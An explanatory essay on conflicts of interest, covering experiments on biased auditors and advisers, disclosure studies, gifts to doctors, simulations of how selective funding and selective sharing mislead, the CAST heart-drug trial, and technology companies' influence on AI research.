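Most of these people were students or young adults doing an unfamiliar task for small sums. Experienced professionals have reputations to protect and training in impartiality, so they might be less biased.

Moore and colleagues also tested 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms. Each auditor judged five difficult cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half read that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The auditors had good reason to watch for bias, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". They had also all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had audited the energy company Enron and then closed.

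This is moderate evidence from a single study. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the auditors' own valuations, which also leaned towards the company, did not differ significantly. However, the two groups differed only in a sentence about who had hired them. Real auditors may work with a client for years, which could increase the bias, but they also face colleagues' reviews and possible lawsuits, which could reduce it.

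Studies of other professions suggest a similar bias. *More Than a Feelin'* (Knutson and colleagues, 2015) reports that psychologists who believed the prosecution had hired them gave criminal defendants higher risk scores than those who believed the defence had, although the facts were the same. Lawyers' predictions in real cases also favour their own side, but as Spamann notes, they chose that side, perhaps because they thought it was right. Eigen and Listokin avoided this problem by randomly assigning law students to sides in mock appeals. The students still came to see the evidence and the moral arguments as strongly favouring their assigned side.

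Babcock and Loewenstein also review a study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found a similar bias in what experienced negotiators considered fair. But the negotiators may have been bargaining rather than reporting their beliefs, and they were not randomly assigned to their jobs.

Experience would cure the bias only if professionals noticed it and noticing it made them fairer. Babcock and colleagues doubt both. A lawyer who does worse in court than expected can blame the judge, and may need many such results before suspecting their own judgment. It seems fair to expect the same bias in professionals, but not to assume it is as large as the gaps between students.

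### Disclosure and the jar of coins

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah write in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Disclosure costs little and lets the adviser carry on as before. It is meant to help listeners discount the advice by the right amount. To do this they have to guess how much the conflict has biased the adviser, and even the agents in the valuation experiment could not judge their own bias.

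Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure on 147 students who estimated the value of coins in six jars. Daylian Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full results. Some students were advisers, who could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The others, the estimators, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read one adviser's suggestion and then guessed the value. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and in one of these a line in large bold type under the advice disclosed this. All advisers also wrote down their own best estimate and earned a bonus for accuracy.

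| Averages (true value $18.16) | Adviser gains from an accurate guess | Adviser gains from a high guess, not disclosed | Adviser gains from a high guess, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's own estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4.00. It also made listeners more suspicious, and they guessed an average of $6.02 below the advice, compared with $3.35 below without disclosure. The extra $2.67 they took off offset only two thirds of the extra exaggeration. Listeners' earnings fell from $1.59 to $1.25 a round, while advisers' earnings rose from $1.50 to $1.86, though both changes narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

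Cain suggests two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. They may have expected listeners to discount the advice and inflated it to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, which he calls moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both explanations in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

Listeners may have had trouble because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have it in mind. Cain describes another experiment in which 112 students answered factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from a person trying to make them answer too high or too low. The students' answers shifted strongly toward the suggestions, and the warnings had no significant effect.

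In the coin experiment, nearly everyone underestimated the value of the jars, so inflated advice often moved listeners closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right ($18.14). Individual guesses were worse, however, because they were more scattered, since some listeners trusted the advice and others rejected it. A critic could say that disclosure failed only because the listeners had little knowledge of their own to rely on.

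Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses near the university in Pittsburgh. Listeners had detailed information about each house and kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and advisers had to write the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. When advisers gained from accuracy, disclosing this made almost no difference ($204,640 against $204,331), so the extra exaggeration came from disclosing a conflict rather than from disclosure itself. This time listeners discounted the advice significantly, which tended to make their estimates more accurate. The experiment supports the finding that disclosure can make advice worse, but the same research group ran it, so it is not an independent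 replication.

Neither experiment included a profession with duties to its clients. Sunita Sah, who co-wrote *The Limits of Transparency*, has since explored the possibility that disclosure can make professionals more careful. A doctor who has to tell a patient about a payment may remember that the patient should come first, or may refuse the payment to avoid an embarrassing conversation. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that some experiments find less harm once norms, feedback or sanctions are present. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A reminder to be honest will not help a sincerely biased doctor much, because the doctor already believes the advice.

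Disclosure may also do harm when the advice is good. Sah and Feiler (2020) examine whether clients lose trust in an adviser after learning of a referral bonus, even if the recommendation is good. A patient who loses trust this way could turn down a treatment that would have helped.

### Gifts to doctors

Doctors who accept small gifts usually deny that a pen or a lunch could change what they prescribe, and few doctors would have thought that a free carton of Camels could influence their opinion. The valuation experiments give some reason to doubt this, since $9 and a client were enough to bias people who were trying to be fair. But the experiments do not isolate the effect of a gift, because the agents had also spent time arguing for the client.

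Laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public offer evidence about real prescriptions. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports a study by Guo and Sriram, who found that a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. If publicity alone made doctors prescribe less, the payments had probably encouraged some of the earlier prescriptions. But prescriptions of both generic and branded drugs fell, which would not be expected if doctors had simply switched from sponsors' brands to cheaper equivalents. Doctors may have become more cautious about these drugs in general.

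The laws had mixed effects on payments. The federal law of 2012 barely changed the average payment but led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors. In states that published payments, doctors who had been accepting less than $100 received less afterwards, while those who had been accepting more than $100 received more. Doctors who had been accepting small amounts may have decided that a free lunch was not worth a public record. This supports Sah's reply for them, but apparently not for the doctors with the largest conflicts.

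A public register also lets journalists and colleagues compare thousands of doctors, whereas a patient who is warned in the consulting room has to judge only one. Patients tend to trust their own doctor. Cain cites research in which many people accepted that conflicts of interest affect doctors in general, but few could imagine them affecting their own doctor.

### Auditors, analysts and rating agencies

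Enron went bankrupt in 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had neither corrected nor exposed the errors. Like other companies, Enron chose its auditor, paid it and could replace it. By 2000 many accounting firms were also earning more from consulting than from auditing, often for the same clients, so an auditor who rejected a company's accounts might lose the firm much more than the audit fee.

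Besides this dependence, auditors face the same pressures as regulators. They may hope for a job with the client, and they may come to share its view of what is normal. The shared outlook is probably the hardest pressure to guard against, because an auditor who sees nothing wrong has no objection to raise. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this process "moral seduction" and use it to explain why professionals often do not realise how compromised they have become. Suppose a client overvalues an asset by 2% one year and adds another 2% each year after that. Each step looks trivial to an auditor who approved the last one, but after ten years the asset is overvalued by about 22%.

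Stock analysts were supposed to be another check on Enron. They worked for investment banks, which had earned $323 million in underwriting fees from the company between 1986 and 2001. Less than a month before the bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed Enron still rated it "buy" or "strong buy". Across all companies, analysts issued about 6 "buy" recommendations for every "sell" in the early 1990s, and about 50 by the end of the decade.

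At that ratio a "buy" gives investors almost no information. Suppose that half the stocks deserved a "buy" and half a "sell". Even if every good stock received a "buy", about 96% of the bad ones must have received one too, so a good stock was at most 1.04 times as likely as a bad one to be rated "buy". At the earlier ratio of 6 to 1, it could have been up to 1.4 times as likely. Investors could see how little a "buy" meant from how rarely analysts said "sell", without knowing whether any particular analyst was corrupt.

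Credit-rating agencies had a similar weakness before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks that put together mortgage bonds paid the agencies to rate them, and many bonds with the highest rating later lost most of their value. Motivated reasoning could have contributed, but banks could also gain by choosing between agencies. For example, three honest agencies might each have a 20% chance of mistakenly giving a weak bond the top rating. If their mistakes are independent and the bank can see all three ratings before paying for one, it has a 49% chance of finding a top rating to publish (1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). An agency that wants more business then has a reason to become less strict.

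In 2000, before Enron collapsed, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, began to require companies to disclose what they paid their auditors and for which services. Lawmakers responded to the accounting scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required more disclosure and increased the criminal penalties for fraud. Moore and colleagues doubt that harsher penalties can reduce bias much, because the threat of prison deters people who know they are cheating, and sincerely biased auditors believe they are being honest. Regulators also separated auditing from consulting, which reduces what an auditor stands to lose by refusing to approve the accounts. However, companies still pay their auditors, an arrangement that researchers later changed in a field experiment.

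## From 2015: models in which funding misleads without corrupt scientists

In the experiments on lawsuits and valuations, people who meant to be fair reached biased conclusions because they had taken a side. But a seller can mislead the public even if every scientist is honest and unbiased, by choosing which scientists to fund or which results to publicise. Since 2015 philosophers of science have used computer simulations to work out when this succeeds. Researchers can exclude all fraud and bias from a simulation and see whether people in it still end up believing something false, but they cannot use it to show what a particular company achieved.

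### Scientists who learn from each other

The simulations build on a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published in 1998 and the philosopher Kevin Zollman later applied to science. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes how it works. Scientists choose between two options, such as an old treatment and a new one. They know that the old treatment works half the time. The new one works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse.

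Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that the new treatment is better. In every round, those who think it is probably better try it on a fixed number of patients. The others use the old treatment and so learn nothing about the new one from their own patients. All of them then apply Bayes' rule, multiplying their odds by the likelihood ratio of their own results and those of their contacts. The simulation ends when everyone is at least 99% sure that the new treatment is better, or when no one is trying it any more.

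Such a community can reach the wrong conclusion without any interference. A run of unlucky results may persuade everyone to abandon the better treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Zollman found that scientists sometimes do better when they communicate less, because a misleading early result reaches fewer of them.

In 2015 Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner added a researcher whose experiments always leaned toward the worse option. According to Weatherall and colleagues, this reversed Zollman's advice, because scientists now did best when they were in close contact. They could also protect themselves by ignoring results that seemed very unlikely given what they already believed. This worked better when studies were large, because skewed data then stood out more. Holman and Bruner's next model did not include a researcher who produced skewed data for a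 fixed purpose.

### Funding researchers who already agree

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner 2017) presents a new model in which researchers use different methods, but none chooses a method to please a sponsor. For example, two doctors testing the same drug may count different things as a success, so the drug looks better in one doctor's results than in the other's.

In the simulations, 20 researchers compare a drug that succeeds 45% of the time with no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time. Each researcher's method shifts these rates up or down by a random amount. A company funds anyone whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points, and the money pays for extra trials. From time to time a researcher leaves, and a newcomer learns a method from one of the others. The more trials a researcher runs,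 the more likely the newcomer is to learn from that person:

chance of learning from a researcher = that researcher's trials ÷ everyone's trials

Without company money, each researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials a round. If all 20 ran 75, and four of them used a method that made the drug look better than it was, a newcomer would have a 20% chance of learning that method. If the company then paid for 100 extra trials by each of the four, they would run 700 of the 1,900 trials, and the chance would rise to 37%. Once eight researchers used the method and received the money, the chance would be 61%, even though no researcher had changed methods.

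Holman and Bruner found that even small amounts of funding made the community significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and larger amounts had a larger effect. Funding had no such effect when everyone used the same method, because the company then had no methods to choose between. A variety of methods, which philosophers often recommend as a protection against error, gave the company a wider choice of researchers. Even without a company, the simulated scientists went wrong more often when their methods varied, so funding doesn't explain every mistake in the model.

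### The heart-rhythm drugs

Holman and Bruner took the idea from a medical disaster. People who survive a heart attack are at greater risk of sudden death if their heartbeat is irregular, so it seemed reasonable that drugs that suppressed the irregular beats would save lives. The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed this in 1979, but he warned that the drugs could make an irregular heartbeat worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged drugs by how many patients died.

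Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic. They measured whether a drug suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks, whereas a study of deaths took years and cost far more. Drug companies preferred to work with them. The companies organised a conference on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate such drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker there argued that measuring the prevention of cardiac deaths was "unreasonably expensive".

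When Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects and began to study the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who still viewed the drugs favourably kept their funding, published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA panels. By the mid-1980s scientists without industry money were also judging the drugs by whether they suppressed irregular beats.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which had US government support, finally tested whether the drugs saved lives. Doctors first gave patients one of three drugs. The main comparison included only the 75% whose irregular beats the drug suppressed, so by the usual measure the drugs had already worked for everyone in it. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of 10 months.

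| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5), or about one extra death for every 22 people treated. Journal Watch (1991) reported a similar final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The researchers kept testing the third drug, moricizine, but stopped early because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on it, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

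Holman and Bruner cite an estimate from Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicines* (1995) that such drugs killed tens of thousands of people, if not hundreds of thousands. This is much less certain than the trial result, because an estimate for the whole country depends on assumptions about other kinds of patients, and the investigators said they did not know whether their findings applied to those patients.

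The case supports the model's claim that funding can mislead without corrupt scientists. Morganroth recommended much the same methods in 1978 and 1986, so company money does not seem to have changed his mind. Many industry-funded researchers also helped lead the trial that exposed the danger, which corrupt scientists would have been unlikely to do. But the model leaves out the pressure on Winkle's colleagues, who could see what had happened to his contracts and so had a reason to avoid awkward questions. The companies' preferred method was also quick and cheap and had a plausible theory behind it, so it might have become popular without their help. It never displaced all other methods, since a pilot study for the trial had already begun in 1982. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* records that study. Selective funding probably contributed to the disaster, but this history does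 not show how much.

### Sharing only the convenient results

A company can also mislead the scientists' audience without influencing the scientists. To model this, Weatherall and colleagues added policy makers, who read research but do none, and a propagandist, who sees every study and forwards to them only those that happen to favour the worse option. The policy makers also hear directly from some of the scientists, and all the results they receive are genuine. In many of the simulations, the scientists still became at least 99% sure of the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite.

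A small example shows how this can happen. A product is either harmful, in which case 60% of trials show a bad sign, or harmless, in which case 40% do. Each study consists of 10 trials. Every bad sign multiplies the odds of harm by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), and every trial without one divides them by 1.5, so a study with k bad signs has a likelihood ratio of

1.5^(2k − 10)

Five bad signs leave the reader's opinion unchanged. Six multiply the odds of harm by 2.25, and four divide them by 2.25.

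Suppose 20 honest teams each study the same harmful product. Their 200 trials should show about 120 bad signs, evidence that favours harm by about 11 million to one. But each team has a 17% chance of seeing four or fewer bad signs in its ten trials, so about three of the 20 studies will look reassuring by luck. If a reader starts at even odds and the company shows them three studies with four bad signs each, their odds of harm fall to 0.09 to one. The table also shows the result if the reader instead finds a few typical studies, with six bad signs each, without the company's help.

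| What the reader sees | Odds of harm | Belief in harm |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 studies | 11 million to 1 | almost 100% |
| The company's 3 studies | 0.09 to 1 | 8% |
| The company's 3 and 2 typical ones | 0.44 to 1 | 31% |
| The company's 3 and 5 typical ones | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |

Weatherall and colleagues likewise found that policy makers who listened to more scientists were harder to deceive. But having more scientists in the field often didn't help if policy makers could still follow only a few of them. With 40 teams instead of 20, the company would have six or seven reassuring studies to share. A reader who saw six of these and five typical ones would be back at 31%.

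The reader's one serious mistake in this example is to treat the company's three studies as a random sample. A reader who knew that there were 20 studies, and that the company would have shared every reassuring one, could work out that the other 17 were not reassuring. About 13 of the 20 should have been reassuring if the product were harmless, so for this reader the same three studies favour the conclusion that the product is harmful by about 100,000 to one.

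Since about 1980, as *Causal Persuasion* (2026) notes, economists have studied senders who can withhold data but cannot fake it. A standard result is that withholding data from a fully informed, suspicious audience is pointless, because the audience assumes the worst about whatever is left out. The policy makers in the simulations are rational only in a narrower sense, since they calculate correctly from what they see but never ask why they are seeing it. Real readers could ask, but they usually don't know how many studies were done, and a company that shows three studies sometimes has only three.

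### Why small studies help the propagandist

If one team ran all 200 trials as a single study, the chance of seeing fewer than 100 bad signs would be less than 1 in 500, so the company would almost certainly have nothing to share. If 20 teams ran 10 trials each, it would have about three studies to share. At the unrealistic extreme of 200 studies with one trial each, about 80 would show no bad sign, and together they would favour safety by more than 100 trillion to one. The scientists collect the same amount of data in all three cases, but splitting it into small studies lets the company separate lucky trials from unlucky ones that a single large study would report together.

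The same is true when a company runs its own studies and publishes only the favourable ones, as in the earlier example of 40 trials of a useless drug. In the simulations, a propagandist with a fixed budget always did best by dividing it into the smallest possible studies. But doing research at all was often a poor use of the money. If many scientists were already working on a difficult question with small studies, they produced plenty of misleading results by chance, and the propagandist could share these at almost no cost. Other scientists' results are also more convincing because the company did not pay for them.

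Journalists can slow the public's progress toward the truth without meaning to mislead anyone. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to present controversial subjects in a balanced way. Weatherall and colleagues therefore simulated a journalist who reported one study from each side in every round. Policy makers still moved toward the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist picked two studies at random. In the example above, two random studies would typically multiply the odds of harm by about 5, and a balanced pair by only about 1.5.

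### Research that distracts

Companies can also fund research on other causes of the harm they are accused of. The research may be excellent and its conclusions true. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) gives the example of Coca-Cola, which funded and publicised research on exercise and body weight. Lack of exercise does contribute to obesity, but someone who hears a lot about it may think less about sugary drinks. The tobacco industry's research committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, who showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. The sugar industry funded research on dietary fat and heart disease, while egg and dairy groups funded research on sugar and heart disease.

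O'Connor and Freeborn show that distraction can work even on a reader who reasons perfectly. Their reader initially thinks there is a 60% chance that sugary drinks lead to obesity and a 40% chance that inactivity does. Learning that obesity has risen raises these estimates to 77% and 52%. If research then proves that inactivity is a cause, the reader's estimate for sugary drinks drops to 63%. Statisticians call this drop "explaining away". Inactivity now accounts for the rise in obesity, so the reader has less reason to blame the drinks.

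This reader may not have been misled, since the evidence on inactivity is true and 63% is the right conclusion from what the reader knows. O'Connor and Freeborn reply that the company promotes information about one cause and leaves the audience with too little about the other. That seems right, but it also means that distraction should work best before there is much direct evidence against the product. Their figures correspond to a 90% chance of a rise in obesity if both causes operate, 80% if only one does and 10% if neither does. A reader who was already 95% sure from direct studies that sugary drinks contribute to obesity would become 98% sure on learning of the rise, then drop only to 96% on learning about inactivity.

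A second cause doesn't make the first less harmful, either. Smokers' risk of lung cancer did not fall when Hueper proved that asbestos causes the disease. Distraction can still delay regulation if politicians have limited time and attention, and a company can gain from the delay even if nobody changes their mind about its product.

O'Connor and Freeborn describe two related tactics. Companies may promote a supposed remedy for the harm their products cause, such as cigarette filters or a vaccine against tooth decay, though this usually requires false or exaggerated claims. They may also draw attention to the side effects of a policy they oppose. For example, politicians backed by oil and gas companies have publicised the danger that wind turbines pose to birds and whales. Scientists worry about this too, but the politicians rarely compare it with the damage fossil fuels do to wildlife.

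### How far the models apply

Selective sharing depends on chance producing enough misleading studies, so it works best when the real effect is small. In the simulations, policy makers usually learned the truth when one option was clearly better. Weatherall and colleagues think selective sharing was an important reason for the long delay in acting against cigarettes, but accept that a model alone cannot prove it. Their model seems to fit passive smoking better. Smokers' own risk of lung cancer is so much larger that far fewer sound studies would have missed it by chance. On smoking itself, the companies probably gained more from research that drew attention away from the harm, and from the many readers who never saw the studies.

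Selective funding works only if the company can tell whose methods favour it. In Holman and Bruner's simulations it knows this exactly. Real companies have to judge from researchers' earlier work, but that can be enough, as it was with Morganroth's and Winkle's 1978 papers. The model also assumes that productive researchers train more successors, which is plausible, but Holman and Bruner did not measure it.

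Both models simplify how scientists learn, since real scientists argue about methods as well as exchanging results. Schöppl (2025), in *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*, modelled scientists who pass arguments to each other. In this model, an industry could steer them toward uninformative experiments, or do private research and reveal only the misleading results. Schöppl concluded that industry influence was a plausible threat even under very optimistic assumptions about the scientists.

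Evidence from real trials is consistent with the models, but also with other explanations. Lundh and colleagues reviewed drug trials and found that sponsored ones were more favourable than others. Selective funding could explain this, but so could choosing a comparison drug that flatters the sponsor's product, or leaving failed trials unpublished. A company probably benefits from several of these at once.

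### Which remedies follow

Weatherall and colleagues recommend fewer and larger studies, and more credit for scientists whose good studies find no effect. Teams that can afford only small studies could combine their data before publishing, so that nobody can select only the convenient results. These remedies address selective sharing, but they would not have helped with the heart drugs. A huge trial that counted irregular beats would only have confirmed more precisely that the drugs suppressed them, whereas CAST gave the right answer because it counted deaths.

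Public money can make selective funding worse. Holman and Bruner simulated a public agency that supported the most productive researchers. Company money had already made some researchers more productive, so the agency often funded the same people. The community did much better when the agency ignored company-funded trials when it judged productivity. Scientists might object to having part of their work disregarded, and the agency would need accurate records of who paid for each trial.

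Companies could instead pay into a common pool and let an independent body choose the recipients. This follows from the model, in which the harm comes from the company's choice of researchers rather than from the money itself. But the body would also have to choose the research questions. Tobacco companies did not pick the individual grants in the American Medical Association's programme, yet they still got years of research that treated a largely settled question as open. O'Connor and Freeborn want more separation between industry and science funding, especially where a company's interests may conflict with public health. That would prevent more of these problems, but some research would lose its main source of money.

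Rules against fraud do little here because nobody has committed any. Publishing every study is more promising, since readers who know about all 20 can no longer be misled by three. One way to achieve this is to register each study publicly before it begins. However, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that a company could analyse its data in private, see the result and only then register the study. If only the company had the data, as is often the case with technology companies, outsiders would have little chance of noticing.

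## 2016 to 2026: company money, data and jobs in AI research

Technology companies can fund selected researchers, as tobacco and drug companies did. They also own much of the data and computing power that AI research needs, and they employ many of the field's best-known scientists. A university researcher may therefore depend on the same company for a grant, access to its systems and a future job.

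### The Grey Hoodie Project

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares "Big Tech" with the tobacco industry in detail. Mohamed Abdalla was a doctoral student in machine learning in Toronto, and his brother Moustafa was a graduate student at Harvard Medical School. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, Philip Morris's plan to recruit scientists for the dispute over passive smoking.

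The brothers listed all 267 tenure-track research professors in the computer science departments of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They then searched the professors' websites and CVs for money from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Forty-nine of the professors had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020, and the brothers counted these as working on AI ethics. The table leaves out professors whose funding the brothers could not establish.

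| Professors with known funding | Had a grant or award from one of the companies | Had any financial tie, including graduate funding and past jobs |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Published on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 58% for AI ethics professors, which has attracted the most attention, is the same as the figure for AI professors in general, so the companies do not seem to have singled out ethicists for grants. The figure is uncertain because the brothers could not classify 16 of the 49 ethics professors. The share would be 39% if none of the 16 had company grants and 71% if all of them did. The 97% includes very weak ties, such as an internship many years earlier.

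These figures measure conflicts of interest, not bias. The brothers did not compare the conclusions of professors with and without company ties, and they could hardly have done so because only one of the 33 had no ties. They also acknowledge that four elite departments may not be typical.

"The Grey Hoodie Project", a paper by the brothers Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, compared the Partnership on AI with the tobacco industry's research committee. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded the Partnership in 2016 to study AI's effects on society and develop good practice. Its members included universities and civil liberties groups. According to the paper, both bodies let companies present outside experts as proof that the companies were acting responsibly. Some members from outside the industry complained that non-profits had no power in the Partnership. Access Now, a human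 rights organisation, left in 2020 because it did not think the Partnership had changed its member companies' attitudes.

This suggests that the Partnership was ineffective, but it does not show that the companies created it to cast doubt on research. Documents from lawsuits do show this for the tobacco committee. The brothers say they cannot prove intent, because no comparable lawsuit has forced the technology companies to release their files. The timing also fits the comparison poorly, since tobacco companies set up their committee in the middle of a crisis, whereas the Partnership began two years before the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data.

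Williams (2021), in *The paper has been very divisive*, reports that academics at one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial". Other early readers thought peer review would catch any bias. The brothers replied that medicine has peer review too. The drug trials support them, because sponsored trials passed the usual quality checks and still favoured their sponsors. A more serious problem is that the brothers chose tobacco partly for its shock value. They say they wanted to use people's "negative gut reaction" to tobacco money, but a reader's disgust at cigarette makers is not evidence about Google. The brothers also disclosed their own ties, including Mohamed's internship at Google, which would have put him among the 97%.

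### What outsiders cannot get

Industry's share of AI research depends on how it is measured. Companies produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024, according to Stanford's annual AI Index, cited in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026). United Nations University puts the share for 2025 at over 90%. Universities have little chance of competing at this scale. In 2021 the US government spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent about as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. But universities still publish a great deal of research, which these figures for models and budgets don't measure.

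Companies now also disclose less about their models. United Nations University notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released major systems without giving details such as the amount of training data or the training time. Fudan University reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers' openness, has fallen from 58 to 40. Companies may want to hide faults, but they also have an ordinary commercial reason for secrecy, since rivals could copy their work.

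Doll and Hill could study smoking by questioning hospital patients, without help from cigarette makers. An AI researcher can question users or pay to use a model, but usually cannot examine its training data or the records of how millions of people use it. Governments have begun providing universities with shared computers, such as Britain's Isambard-AI, but these do not give researchers access to company records.

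The costs also vary by subject. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. One interviewee estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another lost a grant and had to give up a planned $300,000 neuroscience study of how people interact with AI. Independent researchers can therefore still afford much of the technical work on AI, but they have more trouble paying for research on how AI affects people, the subject on which the companies have the richest data.

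### How companies can shape research on their products

Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe several ways technology companies can influence what scientists learn about them. Most of their examples concern social media, especially Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and also develops AI.

The simplest way for a company to control research is to keep unwelcome findings private. Four Meta employees gave Congress documents that they said showed the company had hidden research on risks to children who used its apps and virtual reality headsets. They also said Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data on those risks. Meta replied that any deletion of data would have been to protect children's privacy.

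A company can choose to publish research that reflects well on it. Meta's researchers have reported that Facebook helps people to grieve, improves well-being and encourages voting, and these findings may all be true. They also reported that hate speech fell after Facebook banned several important accounts, but it was falling on other platforms at the same time, so the bans may not have been the cause. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no published Facebook study of a measure that had failed, although the company has probably tried many such measures.

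Companies can also apply a lower standard of proof to benefits than to harms. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least as large less than 5% of the time. One Meta study of benefits to well-being used a looser limit of 0.1. Meta and a group of academics used a stricter test when they studied whether its platforms harmed the 2020 US election. They found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. Adjusting for the number of outcomes tested raised the p-value to 0.076, so they treated the result as not significant. It would have been significant under the well-being study's limit, even after the adjustment.

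The adjustment was reasonable, because testing 20 outcomes with no real effect gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% limit (1 − 0.95^20). The looser limit for benefits is harder to defend. But different teams ran these studies, and the election team included academics, so the contrast does not prove that Meta had a policy of favouring good news.

What a study measures can matter as much as the threshold. Twitter's researchers tested user-written fact-checking notes by measuring how much people shared a post after a note appeared. Most of the sharing had already happened by then, so the notes looked more effective at stopping a false claim than they were.

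Companies may also choose whom and what to fund. Besides the selective funding that Holman and Bruner modelled, they can support research that draws attention from the product to its users. A Facebook study argued that users were more responsible than its algorithm for political polarisation. Google, Facebook and Twitter have funded or assisted research on labels and other "nudges" that discourage people from sharing false posts. Such research can be useful, but it gives regulators little information about how the companies should change their algorithms.

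A company that controls data can make independent work slow or risky. Researchers who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for data that turned out to be badly incomplete. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. X can withdraw its own data without the kind of court action that Philip Morris used to obtain its critics' data.

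Companies can also choose which academics they work with. The two academics who led the 2020 election project already had ties to Meta, and Meta had to approve every experiment. An independent observer called this "independence by permission". During the study, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content without telling the public, and the published papers did not mention them. Meta may have wanted to protect the election, but the measures also made its platforms look less harmful than they normally were.

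Bak-Coleman and colleagues show that a technology company can do all this without fraud, but they chose their examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples cannot show how common it is. O'Connor, one of the paper's four authors, also helped develop several of the simulations of industry influence, so the paper's agreement with those models is not independent support for them.

### Citations to company-funded papers

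*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) classified 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 by the funders their authors thanked. It counted 216 companies as industry funders, many more than the few usually called Big Tech.

| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median number of citations |
|---|---|---|
| A company | 4,801 | 86 |
| Only public or non-profit funders | 25,190 | 44 |
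| None | 19,820 | 10 |

Company-funded papers made up about 10% of the total. Their share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Other researchers cited them more often than the other papers.

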